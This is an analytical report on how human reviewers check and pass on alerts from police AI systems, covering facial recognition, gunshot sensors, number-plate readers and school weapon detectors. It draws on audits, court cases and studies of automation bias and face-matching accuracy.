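The College of Policing's guidance on live facial recognition excludes phone searches, as does Devon and Cornwall's policy. Both describe a phone search as fundamentally different because a human has chosen to submit the image. This is a fair reason to write separate rules, since the officer does not scan everyone who walks past. But it does not justify a weaker review, because choosing whom to search for does not check whether the software has found the right person.

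A colleague elsewhere who hasn't been told what the officer suspects could compare the two images before the officer relies on the match. That would take longer, and the officer might have no power to keep the person waiting. The check would matter most if the officer was about to make an arrest.

Ottawa's police plan to restrict the software to five analysts rather than give it to every officer, according to Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition*. Five analysts can each get far more practice than hundreds of officers who search occasionally, but they cannot easily answer every officer who needs to identify someone at the roadside.

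### Edmonton's silent body cameras

Police in Edmonton, Canada, tested facial recognition cameras in "Silent Mode", meaning that the officers wearing them would get no alerts while on duty. According to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers would wear the cameras from December 3 to the end of the month. The software would search for faces whenever a camera was recording, and specially trained officers would check the possible matches later.

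The police body cameras searched for about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watchlist, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The list included people with warnings from previous encounters with police and people wanted for serious crimes.

Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* confirms that possible matches went to trained reviewers. It also reports that a "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week and that police asked to extend the trial by three weeks. The police had not reported on the trial by April 2026 and do not appear to have published results since, so there is no public figure for how many alerts the cameras raised or how many were false.

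Silent testing is a good way to find a system's errors before they harm anyone. Body cameras may make those errors easier to detect than street cameras do, because they often record an officer asking for someone's name. But because the trial was silent, it could not show how officers would respond to an alert. Edmonton Police Service wants the technology to make officers aware of dangerous people, which means warning them during an encounter. An officer facing an angry man cannot safely compare two photographs on a screen, and a false warning that the man is violent could make the encounter more dangerous for both of them. If Edmonton switches the alerts on, it will need either a second person to review them within seconds or a rule about what an officer may do with an unreviewed warning.

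The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Who reviews | How long they have | What they see | Who may say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, British Transport Police | Operator, then engagement officer | No set limit; until the person is out of reach | Camera and watchlist images, and why police are interested | Either reviewer; the Silver Commander can stop the deployment |
| Stored images, Metropolitan Police | Operator, then investigator | No set limit | Operator: ranked candidates and scores. Investigator: the operator's report | Operator; investigator, with recorded reasons for taking no action |
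| Stored images, New York | Trained analyst, colleagues and supervisor, then detective | No set limit | Analyst: pool of candidates. Detective: original image and a warning | Supervisor; detective, who needs other evidence to go further |
| Phone search, with no added check | The officer who ran it | As long as the person stays or the law allows | The person and the search result | The same officer |
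| Edmonton trial | Trained officers, afterwards | No street deadline | Recorded footage and possible matches | The later reviewers, with no stop depending on their answer |

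## How do gunshot, number-plate, weapon and call-handling systems hand over?

Someone reviewing a facial recognition alert has two photographs to compare. A gunshot reviewer has a few seconds of sound, and an officer responding to a number-plate alert may have only a string of characters read out over the radio. Gunshot and number-plate alerts also tend to pass through more organisations, so any correction has to pass through them too.

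### Gunshot sensors

After ShotSpotter's software classifies a suspected gunshot, an employee at the company's Incident Review Center listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and checks how many sensors picked up the sound. The company designed this review to take less than 60 seconds, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (June 2024).

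If the reviewer decides the sound was gunfire, the police department's Operations Division receives an alert. Its computer system creates an incident and routes it to the local precinct, where officers see it on their phones. Police can also check nearby street cameras. In June 2023 officers responded to all 940 alerts, so in practice the company's reviewer decided whether police went.

In 2023 the Associated Press obtained the confidential 19-page document that guided those reviewers. Reviewers consider the rhythm of the sound, whether its visual pattern resembles "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether they have "100% certainty" that it was gunfire, though a compelling recording can override everything else.

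A reviewer who took the certainty test literally would reject a lot of real gunfire. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics specialist who read the document, said some recordings are obvious and others are just a series of pings. Other experts thought the time pressure would instead push reviewers to call doubtful sounds gunshots.

In 2021 the company said its reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time, which is good evidence that they don't simply approve whatever it suggests. But the figure doesn't show how often the reviewers were right, or how many changes went in each direction. The direction matters because changing "gunshot" to "firework" prevents a police response, while the opposite change creates one.

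In a Chicago murder case, ShotSpotter's software classified a noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer relabelled it as a gunshot. Prosecutors used ShotSpotter data in charging Michael Williams with shooting a man inside his car in 2020. He spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The dismissal doesn't prove that the reviewer misheard the sound, and neither does the 98% score, unless the software's confidence scores are calibrated.

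Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, told the Associated Press that the company should test whether its software performs better with a human reviewer than without one. The company replied that its data on millions of incidents already prove that human review improves accuracy.

### What an unconfirmed gunshot alert means

New York's auditors examined eight months of alerts from 2022 and 2023 and found that police had confirmed between 8% and 20% of them as shootings, depending on the month. An alert counted as confirmed if police found evidence such as a gun, shell casings or video, or if there was a victim, an eyewitness, an arrest at the scene or a 911 call reporting a shooting. The 940 alerts in June 2023 broke down as follows:

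- 122 confirmed (13%)
- 47 unfounded, for example because the noise was firecrackers (5%)
- 771 unconfirmed, because officers found too little evidence either way (82%).

The 87% of alerts that police did not confirm were not necessarily all false. In a letter to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) pointed out that revolvers don't eject their casings, some shooters pick casings up, and many bullets hit nobody. Victims may leave before police arrive, and witnesses may refuse to talk. The company also supplied recordings from unconfirmed alerts in which it considers the gunfire obvious.

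These are good objections, but they don't show that the unconfirmed alerts were correct. The share of June's alerts that were right could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the 771 were gunfire, to 95%, if all were. Even 13% could be slightly too high, because a firework that triggers an alert can also sound like a gunshot to a 911 caller. SoundThinking claims 97% accuracy across all its customers, and an analytics firm it commissioned has verified that figure. But measuring accuracy requires knowing which alerts were wrong, and officers in New York usually couldn't tell.

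The police department argued that later investigation may confirm more shootings, but it does not track those results, so neither side can use them to settle the argument. Recording them would take little effort and would narrow the range.

The department's contract with the company also sheds little light on false alerts. It sets a target of 90% for this measure:

performance = published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

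The formula has no penalty for false alerts, so every published alert raises the score, whether or not anyone fired a gun. In Manhattan in February 2022 there were 105 published alerts, 25 missed shootings and five wrongly dismissed ones, for a score of 78%. If reviewers had also published 165 firework bangs as gunfire that month, the score would have reached 90% without the system detecting one more shooting. The auditors did not accuse the company of doing this, but the company owes the city a credit worth two weeks' fees for a borough that misses the target in two months of a quarter.

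A longer review might reduce false alerts, but it would delay officers. The auditors calculated that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average in June 2023, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 calls about shots outdoors. A second minute of review would use up most of that 98-second lead. SoundThinking objects to the comparison because the alerts and calls did not necessarily concern the same incidents, and because most gunfire produces no call. When nobody reports a shooting, an alert delayed by a minute is still much better for police than no alert.

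Police spent an average of 32 minutes investigating each unconfirmed alert. The auditors treated this time as potential waste, which is too harsh if many of the alerts came from real gunfire. How officers treat the people they find nearby is the more serious concern. Only about one alert in eight leads to evidence of a shooting, so an alert is a good reason to go and look but weak grounds for suspecting whoever is there.

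### Number plates: two errors and two checks

Reading the plate by eye before a stop catches a misread character, but not an out-of-date hot list (the list of wanted plates). For example, police may return a stolen car to its owner but leave its plate on the list, and another officer may then stop the owner for driving it.

Officers also need to confirm with a dispatcher or a database that the plate is still wanted, because each check catches errors that the other can miss.

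| Error | Reading the plate by eye | Checking the current record |
|---|---|---|
| Misread character | Catches it | Misses it if the misread number is also wanted |
| Recovered car still on the hot list | Misses it | Catches it if someone has updated the record |
| Same number on another state's plate | Catches it if the officer checks the state | Catches it if the officer compares the state and vehicle |
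| Wanted car with an innocent driver | Misses it | Misses it |

The third error can be as dangerous as a misread. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held Brittney Gilliam and four girls at gunpoint because her SUV's plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana.

### Green v. San Francisco

Denise Green, a 47-year-old with no criminal record, was driving her burgundy Lexus through San Francisco at about 11:15 p.m. on 30 March 2009 when a camera on a police car misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. The appeal court's opinion, *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014), describes what followed.

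The photograph was too dark and blurred for Officer Alberto Esparza to read, and he had not seen the plate himself. He and his partner had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the alert in case a colleague could act on it. He described a dark Lexus, read out the number and asked the dispatcher to check it. The dispatcher confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted and said it belonged to a gray GMC truck.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim, who was patrolling nearby, heard this and saw Green drive past. He noticed that the first three characters of her plate matched. He followed her while he waited for backup and stopped right behind her at a red light, but he never read the whole plate. He later admitted that if he had read it, he would have had no reasonable suspicion to stop her.

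At least four officers took part in the stop. They pointed guns at Green, and Kim ordered her to her knees and handcuffed her. They searched her and her car and found nothing. Kim checked Green's full plate number only after the search, and discovered that the car was hers and nobody had reported it stolen. Green said the stop lasted up to 20 minutes.

San Francisco trained its officers to make both checks. The database check worked as intended, but it could not catch the error because the number the camera produced belonged to a wanted vehicle. Nobody made the visual check. The city argued that the officers in the camera car were responsible for it, while Green argued that the officer making the stop could reasonably be expected to do it. Neither side could point to a policy that settled the question.

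The trial judge ruled for the city without a jury trial. He thought Kim could reasonably assume that Esparza had read the plate, because Esparza never said he hadn't. The appeal court reversed that ruling in 2014. It agreed that officers can generally rely on what colleagues tell them, so Kim could reasonably have relied on Esparza if Esparza had wrongly told him that the plate matched. But Esparza had told him nothing about a visual check, and a jury could find it unreasonable to treat that silence as confirmation.

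The court also thought the difference between a gray truck and a burgundy Lexus arguably called for a closer look. The city answered that thieves sometimes put stolen plates on other cars. That is a fair reason to keep following the Lexus, but it also gives officers more reason to read the plate.

The court sent the claims of wrongful detention, false arrest and excessive force back for a jury to consider, without deciding that the police had acted unlawfully. It also refused, at that stage, to give Kim qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violate clearly established rights.

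A force could avoid this confusion by making the officer who stops the car responsible for reading its plate, since that officer will normally be behind it. The officer who passes on an alert should also say which checks have not been done. If Esparza had added "plate not read by eye", Kim would have known to read it at the red light.

### How the Kenwood cancellation got lost

In October 2025, police handcuffed a student at Kenwood High School whose bag of chips had set off a weapon alert, even though reviewers had done their job correctly. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported its findings.

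Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. The principal got it as a text message, opened the linked video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in a separate text, which the inspector general found someone could overlook while zooming in on the student's hand on a phone. The principal noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

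She called the school's police officer 11 minutes after the cancellation, so a faster review would not have helped. Her call also changed how the information sounded. Baltimore County Public Schools says the first patrol officer responded to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". An officer who heard that would reasonably assume a witness had seen a gun, but the only evidence was an image that reviewers had already rejected.

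Body-camera footage shows officers gathering to look at the alert image after they had handcuffed and searched 16-year-old Taki Allen. Several concluded that the object in it looked more like a bag than a weapon, WMAR reported. They might have approached him differently if they had studied the picture on the way. The police department says the officers responded appropriately to the information they had.

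The school system retrained administrators and police, and told administrators to take concerns to its safety director or the executive director of schools. The inspector general also wanted more training, but could not verify the school system's claim that principals had originally been trained in person, because nobody produced attendance logs. The office also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the school system review how many people receive them. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the office was also concerned that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved.

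Sending unreviewed alerts to fewer people would probably help more than another training session. The system has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required anyone to notify police, so a principal who receives them all gets about 100 alerts for each one that matters. On October 20, waiting for the reviewers would have delayed the principal's message by about two minutes.

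Two minutes could be vital in a real attack, though, because a principal could use them to lock doors and move students. The school system could keep the early warning but label it as under review, and later replace the image on everyone's screen with the reviewers' decision, so that anyone who opened the old picture would see if staff had cancelled the alert.

The inspector general also considered complaints of racial bias, since Allen is black. The office found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and ignores race. But software can make more errors about one group without using race as an input, and checking for this would require comparing false alerts across groups. Allen's grandfather raised the separate question of whether the principal would have contacted police if the students had been white.

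### What the Kenwood students allege

Allen and three other students sued on 17 November 2026. Their lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, allege on their case page, *Omnilert*, that the company's reviewers missed the error before school and police officials caught it. If so, people caught the error only in the second round of human review.

The students also allege that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the county police. A screenshot is a particularly bad way to pass on an alert because it doesn't update, so anyone who received it would see the suspected gun but not the cancellation.

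The alert also gave a 90% probability that there was a gun, according to *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026). A principal could easily take that figure literally. Because fewer than one alert in 100 requires a call to police, the figure would be badly misleading if the software routinely attached it to alerts.

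The lawyers want dispatch systems to log cancellations automatically and want dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. They also want officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. All three measures would have addressed weaknesses in the Kenwood response.

The proposal that designated reviewers must agree before anyone overrides a cancellation needs an exception, because reviewers will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal who sees the gun herself should call 911 immediately. If she has only looked at the same image as the reviewers, she has no new evidence and should speak to them first.

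### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes software flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Seminole County, Florida. He was wearing camouflage and holding a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to a police report described in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County...* (2025). ZeroEyes' analysts are supposed to confirm a weapon before the company notifies police or schools, but TechSpot observed that this check apparently failed.

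The school went into lockdown and an officer searched the classrooms. Zalaznick reports in *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* that dispatchers then told the officer that, on a closer look at the image, the rifle might be a band instrument. The first reviewers in Florida were wrong, but the correction reached the officer at the scene, whereas officers at Kenwood drew their guns even though the reviewers there were right.

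The clarinet incident also shows the limits of remote review. An analyst watching cameras in many states sees far more suspected weapons than any school employee and should get better at recognising them, but somebody at the school would be more likely to know that a boy in that corridor played in the band.

### Callers who may be in danger

Someone who contacts a police chat or voice assistant is already asking for help, whereas a camera or sensor raises an alert to bring in a human. The assistant's software determines whether a human sees the message, so if it misses a sign of danger, there may be no alert for anyone to review.

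Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary introduced an online assistant called Bobbi in late 2025. It answers common non-emergency questions and transfers the conversation to a member of staff if it can't answer or the user asks for a person. In the United States, some emergency centres use voice assistants from companies such as Aurelian on their non-emergency lines. The assistants are designed to transfer a caller to a dispatcher when they detect an emergency.

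Bobbi's two triggers work well for someone who is stuck or knows they need a person. They are less reliable for a woman who asks how to report harassment while her former partner is outside the door, because the assistant can answer her question and she may not think to ask for a human. A safe rule needs a third trigger, based on signs of immediate danger, that applies even when the software can answer the question.

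Such a trigger should be quite sensitive. Suppose ten of every 1,000 conversations involve someone in danger, and the trigger catches nine of them while wrongly transferring 5% of the rest. Staff would receive about 59 conversations. If a more sensitive trigger caught all ten but wrongly transferred 10% of the rest, they would receive 109. At five minutes per unnecessary transfer, finding the last person would take about four more hours of staff time. That seems clearly worthwhile if she is in immediate danger.

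A force can't tell whether an assistant works from the number of transfers alone. It also has to read a sample of the conversations the software didn't transfer, to find people who should have been handed over. The sample should include conversations that ended abruptly, since a user may have stopped typing because somebody came into the room.

The transfer can also fail. The member of staff should receive the whole conversation, so that a frightened person doesn't have to explain everything again. If nobody is free, the assistant should tell the user to call 999 rather than leave them waiting in a queue.

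### Where a correction has to arrive

The systems differ most in whether the review happens before or after other people learn of the alert.

| System | Time for review | Reviewer's employer | What happens to a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter, New York | Less than 60 seconds | Supplier | Police never receive a sound that the reviewer dismisses |
| Number plates, San Francisco, 2009 | Until officers stop the car | Police | Officers found the error only after the stop |
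| Omnilert, Baltimore County | About two minutes at Kenwood | School system and police; also the supplier, the students allege | The principal missed it and patrol officers came anyway |
| ZeroEyes, Florida | Before police or the school hear of it | Supplier | Dispatchers told the officer who was searching the school |
| Bobbi | While the user stays in the chat | Police | Staff can correct the assistant only if they see the conversation |

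Reviewing alerts before sending them out is safer when the reviewer rejects one, because nobody has to be recalled. But if the reviewer wrongly approves a false alert, the people who receive it may be slower to question it because a specialist has apparently confirmed it. A supplier's reviewers also work for a company whose contract may reward some errors and penalise others, as New York's formula does.

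Sending the alert out during the review warns people earlier, but correcting it for every original recipient may not be enough. At Kenwood, the principal's report passed through two intermediaries before it reached the patrol officers, so a cancellation sent only to the original 15 people would not necessarily have reached any of those officers. The dispatch desk is therefore the best place to catch a cancelled alert, because the request for officers has to pass through it however many people have relayed the alert.

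## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of the software's mistakes but approve many of them. When researchers watched police review live alerts in London, officers rejected only about half of the false ones. In laboratory tests, trained specialists compare faces much better than students or ordinary passport staff. But people are more likely to accept a wrong match when a computer or a colleague has already labelled it correct.

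### What reviewers did in the London trials

The Metropolitan Police ran ten trial deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, observed the last six from the control rooms and the street. They analysed 42 alerts:

- Reviewers rejected 16 and accepted 26.
- Officers lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22.
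- Identity checks showed that eight of those 22 were the right person and 14 were not.

If all 16 rejections were correct, the software produced at least 30 false alerts and reviewers passed 14 of them, or 47%. If the four people who disappeared were also false matches, the rate rises to 53%. Nobody checked whether any of the 16 rejected people were on the watchlist. If any were, the rate would be higher still.

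The review was still worth doing, because 36% of the stops were correct, compared with 19% of the alerts. Officers also discovered the mistake in all 14 wrong stops, but only after stopping the person.

London's software has since become far more accurate, but there is no sign that its reviewers have.

| | Trials observed by Fussey and Murray | September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 42 | 2,077 |
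| False alerts | At least 30, if all rejections were right | 10 |
| False alerts that led to a stop or conversation | 14 | 6 |
| Share of false alerts that passed review | 47% | 60% |

Nearly all of the fall in wrongful stops per alert came from the software. The samples are too small to show whether reviewers got better or worse, and today's reviewers also face harder cases because the software has improved.

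Fussey and Murray also found that reviewers worked inconsistently and showed a "presumption to intervene". The force's current policy includes a similar presumption, as it generally expects officers to engage after an alert, subject to their review. According to the journalist Tony Thompson's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019), the force attacked the report's findings. It had earlier declined to use its right of reply to a draft.

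### How well people compare strangers' faces

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well staff at the Australian Passport Office match strangers' faces. These staff use facial recognition to catch people applying under a false name. Participants saw an applicant's photograph above eight candidates that the software had picked from more than a million passport images. They had 18 seconds to choose a match or answer that there was none. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant.

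The 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists in their daily work were right 48% of the time, the same as 48 untrained students and members of the public. Someone who answered "none" every time would have scored 50% but caught no frauds. Years in the job made no difference to accuracy, and individual officers scored anywhere from 20% to 85%.

Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, scored 69%. They overlooked the applicant as often as everyone else did, but they were much less likely to pick the wrong person. This is the more useful skill for police, because picking the wrong person can lead to an arrest.

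These results are more than a decade old, and the task was hard because the adults' photographs were typically taken almost ten years apart. Software has improved a great deal since then, so it is more likely to put the right person near the top of the list.

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) gave the same kind of test to seven "super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural ability to recognise faces. They scored 76%, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. The gap between super-recognisers and examiners could easily be due to chance.

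A force can't rely on the "super-recogniser" label alone, though. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, cite a study of 30 police officers identified as super-recognisers in earlier screening. Only three were consistently more accurate across three difficult tests.

With more time, specialists do very well. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs. All except the students had three months to finish. The researchers measured how often a participant would rate a random matching pair as more alike than a random non-matching pair, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The median scores were:

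- 0.93 for forensic examiners
- 0.87 for facial reviewers, who do faster and less rigorous comparisons
- 0.83 for super-recognisers
- 0.76 for fingerprint examiners
- 0.68 for students.

Examiners rarely made confident mistakes. They gave the highest "same person" rating to fewer than 1% of the pairs that showed different people. But at least one person in every specialist group did worse than the median student, so a force should test each reviewer before relying on them.

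Specialists also differ in how they express doubt. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used the whole range of a seven-point scale, while super-recognisers tended to be highly confident that faces did or did not match. A force with a special rule for doubtful matches needs reviewers who will say when they are in doubt.

The same 2018 study tested four algorithms. One from 2015 matched the median student, and the best one from 2017 scored 0.96, slightly above the median examiner. Modern systems are far more accurate than the average person on good photographs. But police need to know whether a reviewer can tell that a match is wrong when the software can't, and a person's average score doesn't show that.

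### How an earlier answer changes a reviewer's judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces with labels from a fictitious computer, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels swayed participants even though they had been told to ignore them. The researchers suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces.

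Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that explanation. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed answers from 343, who judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair with a label, attributed to a computer or another person, that marked the faces as the same or different. The labels were unrelated to whether the faces actually matched.

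| What volunteers were told | Matching pairs they accepted | Non-matching pairs they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| Nothing | 70% | 19% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Psychologists separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from how much evidence the person wants before saying yes. They measure the ability like this:

*d′* = z(share of matching pairs accepted) − z(share of non-matching pairs accepted)

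Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. *d′* was 1.24 with the "same" label, 1.38 with the "different" label and 1.39 with neither, and the differences could be chance. It should have fallen if the labels had distracted people from the faces. The labels clearly changed how alike two faces had to look before volunteers called them a match. These volunteers were already looking at the faces, so telling reviewers to look more carefully may not help much.

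The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces.

Police reviewers see an alert only after the software has returned "same", so the relevant comparison is between 19% and 25%. About six more false alerts in every 100 would get through. This effect is real but fairly modest, and it may be larger when faces are hard to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the software's answer when the faces were masked. A hood or scarf could have the same effect in the street.

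### Similarity scores and criminal records

Many systems show reviewers more than the software's verdict. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to act as facial examiners in two simulated searches. Each search showed a real suspect's image from a surveillance camera and three candidates, all presumably innocent.

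In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the suspect, rating him 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.2 for the lowest-scored candidate. But the scores didn't affect whom they identified. Each candidate received about a third of the identifications.

In the other search, the researchers randomly assigned each of the three candidates a different background: one was said to have committed similar crimes, one to have been in prison at the time of the robbery and one to have served in the military. Among participants who identified somebody, 51% chose the man with the criminal past and 23% chose the former serviceman. The other 26% chose the man who had been in prison, even though he could not have committed the robbery.

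The last result suggests that some participants weren't reading carefully. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-question attention check. The two searches also differed in the race of the faces (white in one, black in the other) as well as the type of information, and most participants were white. So the study can't establish that a criminal record misleads people more than a score does.

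It still gives police a good reason to keep a candidate's record from whoever compares the faces. The record doesn't show whether two photographs are of the same man. NEC's product adds police warnings to an incident, and reviewers could see them before deciding whether the faces match.

The case for hiding scores is weaker. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked people to judge 160 pairs of faces with help from a real algorithm. One group of 54 saw its similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount. But the group without scores became more inclined to say "match", and grew overconfident about the pairs for which the software's result was least certain. The group that saw scores was more cautious about matches near the threshold.

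The groups took part in separate experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to them. The algorithm also made no mistakes on these faces, so nobody saw a wrong match with a high score, which is the case where showing a score is most dangerous.

These results are compatible. Reviewers who already know the software's verdict, as they do with every live alert, can use the score to judge when to be careful. Otherwise, they should compare the faces before learning the verdict. Stewart and Kukucka suggest logging any change of mind after the reviewer sees the score.

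### Why rare mistakes are hard to catch

People often miss things they seldom see. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants missed about 25% of mismatched face pairs when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only 10% were. In London, about 0.5% of alerts are false. At that rate, an operator who handled 11 alerts per deployment, the average in Manchester, would see a false one about once every 19 deployments.

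Reviewers who become readier to accept matches are responding at least partly to the odds. When there are 207 true alerts for each false one, a reviewer needs very strong evidence to conclude that an alert is wrong. For example, a reviewer might notice a difference in the jaw that is 20 times as common between photographs of two people as between two photographs of one person. The odds that the alert is right would fall from 207 to 1 to about 10 to 1 (207 ÷ 20), so it would still be about 91% likely to be correct.

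The calculation assumes that the jaw gives the reviewer information the software hadn't already used. If so, the reviewer would be right to believe the match, but an approach would still have about a one in 11 chance of bothering the wrong person. An operator with that kind of doubt could ask a colleague to look or tell the engagement officer about the jaw, which is better than choosing only between "match" and "no match".

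### What happens when reviewers hurry

People typically take five or six seconds to compare two faces when they have no time limit. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave 129 people two, five or ten seconds to look at each pair. The participants recorded an answer, saw the answer of a simulated system they knew was 92.3% accurate, and could then change their own.

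Participants were right 65% of the time on average on their own, and 79% with the system's help. Their unaided accuracy was about 63% after two seconds and 68% after ten. So an officer who confirms a match in two seconds gives up some accuracy, but she would still make many mistakes with a longer look.

When the system was wrong about a pair of faces, people did worse after seeing its answer than before. Those who had only guessed at first switched to the wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had felt certain. The participants were members of the public, and the faces had already disappeared when they saw the system's answer, whereas a police operator can usually look again.

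Hua and colleagues found no clear evidence for their prediction that people in a hurry would accept more of the system's mistakes. The system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

### Lookalikes from a very large search

A large database also makes reviewers' mistakes more likely. Suppose one stranger in a million looks enough like a suspect to fool a reviewer. A police line-up of ten people will almost never include such a lookalike by chance. A database the size of the Police National Database, with 16.5 million faces, would contain about 16 lookalikes, and a good algorithm will put them at the top of its list. White and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their passport lists, where reviewers struggled even when the applicant wasn't in the list.

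A live deployment also makes a huge number of comparisons. A force that scans 20,000 people against a watchlist of 9,700, about the size of one used at Oxford Circus, compares 194 million pairs of faces. The threshold removes nearly everyone who isn't on the watchlist, but those who remain are likely to look very similar to someone who is.

People's judgements of resemblance only partly match the software's, however. When Mueller and colleagues asked a separate group to rate how alike faces looked, the ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the algorithm's scores for matching pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that people and software ranked the pairs in the same order. The correlation for mismatched pairs was 0.43, but there were only 16 of those. People therefore seem to have some chance of noticing errors that the software misses.

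### A second reviewer who knows the first one's answer

A second reviewer helps most when the two people judge the match separately. Curley and colleagues showed 195 people short videos of someone walking down a corridor, each followed by a photograph of a face. Before most of the photographs, they told participants whether a super-recogniser had supposedly accepted or rejected the match, and this answer was often wrong.

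When the photograph showed somebody else, participants were right 79% of the time with no earlier opinion, 83% after hearing "no match" and about 76% after hearing "match". When the photograph did show the person in the video, a wrong "no match" cut their accuracy from 82% to about 76%. Participants who were better at recognising faces were no less affected by wrong opinions, though only one of them scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser.

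The participants relied on memory, whereas police reviewers can compare two images side by side. But Howard and colleagues found a similar effect when faces were shown side by side. New York's extra reviewers don't judge separately, so they may be less of a safeguard than the same number of separate reviewers would be.

Figures from Howard and colleagues give a rough idea of how much it helps to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second. If two reviewers judged independently and each passed 19% of false matches, together they would pass 3.6%. If the second knew that the first had said "same" and therefore passed 25%, together they would pass about 4.8%. Hiding the first answer would prevent roughly a quarter of the errors that get past both reviewers. It would help less with close lookalikes, which can fool both reviewers anyway.

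### How officers use advice on the job

Police officers don't accept everything a computer tells them. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether the system's advice matched what an officer would probably think and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the advice when it fitted their own judgement. Explanations did not affect their trust.

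An officer with sound judgement may reject the machine's bad advice. But if the officer already suspects the wrong man, a false match will seem to confirm the suspicion. This danger is greatest when officers search from their phones, because they have chosen whom to photograph. An operator looking at two strangers on a screen has no such suspicion, so automation bias is probably the greater danger there.

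Spain's VioGén system shows why a low rate of disagreement is hard to interpret. It estimates the risk that a woman who has reported abuse will be attacked again, and its score helps determine how much protection police give her. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases. Officers could reportedly raise the score but not lower it.

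The 95% therefore includes scores that officers thought were too high but could not lower, as well as scores that were right. To tell whether officers deferred too much, someone would have to find out how often they left a score unchanged when it turned out to be too low.

A one-way override is defensible because underestimating the danger to a woman can lead to her death. The equivalent rule for face matches would let a reviewer reject an alert but never upgrade a weak one. ShotSpotter's reviewers, by contrast, can change the software's decision in either direction.

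### How an alert changes suspicion

Normally an officer notices something, becomes suspicious and decides whether to act. With live facial recognition, the suspicion starts with the software, before the officer compares any faces. In a 2021 paper summarised in Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*, the sociologists Fussey, Davies and Innes argue that officers become intermediaries, interpreting a suggestion that came from outside their own judgement. They write that the technology has "a framing and priming role in how suspicion is generated".

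The watchlist adds to this effect because police build it largely from custody photographs, so the cameras direct officers' attention to people police have arrested before. The researchers call this "bureaucratic suspicion", because it depends on a person's category in a database rather than on anything the officer has seen them do.

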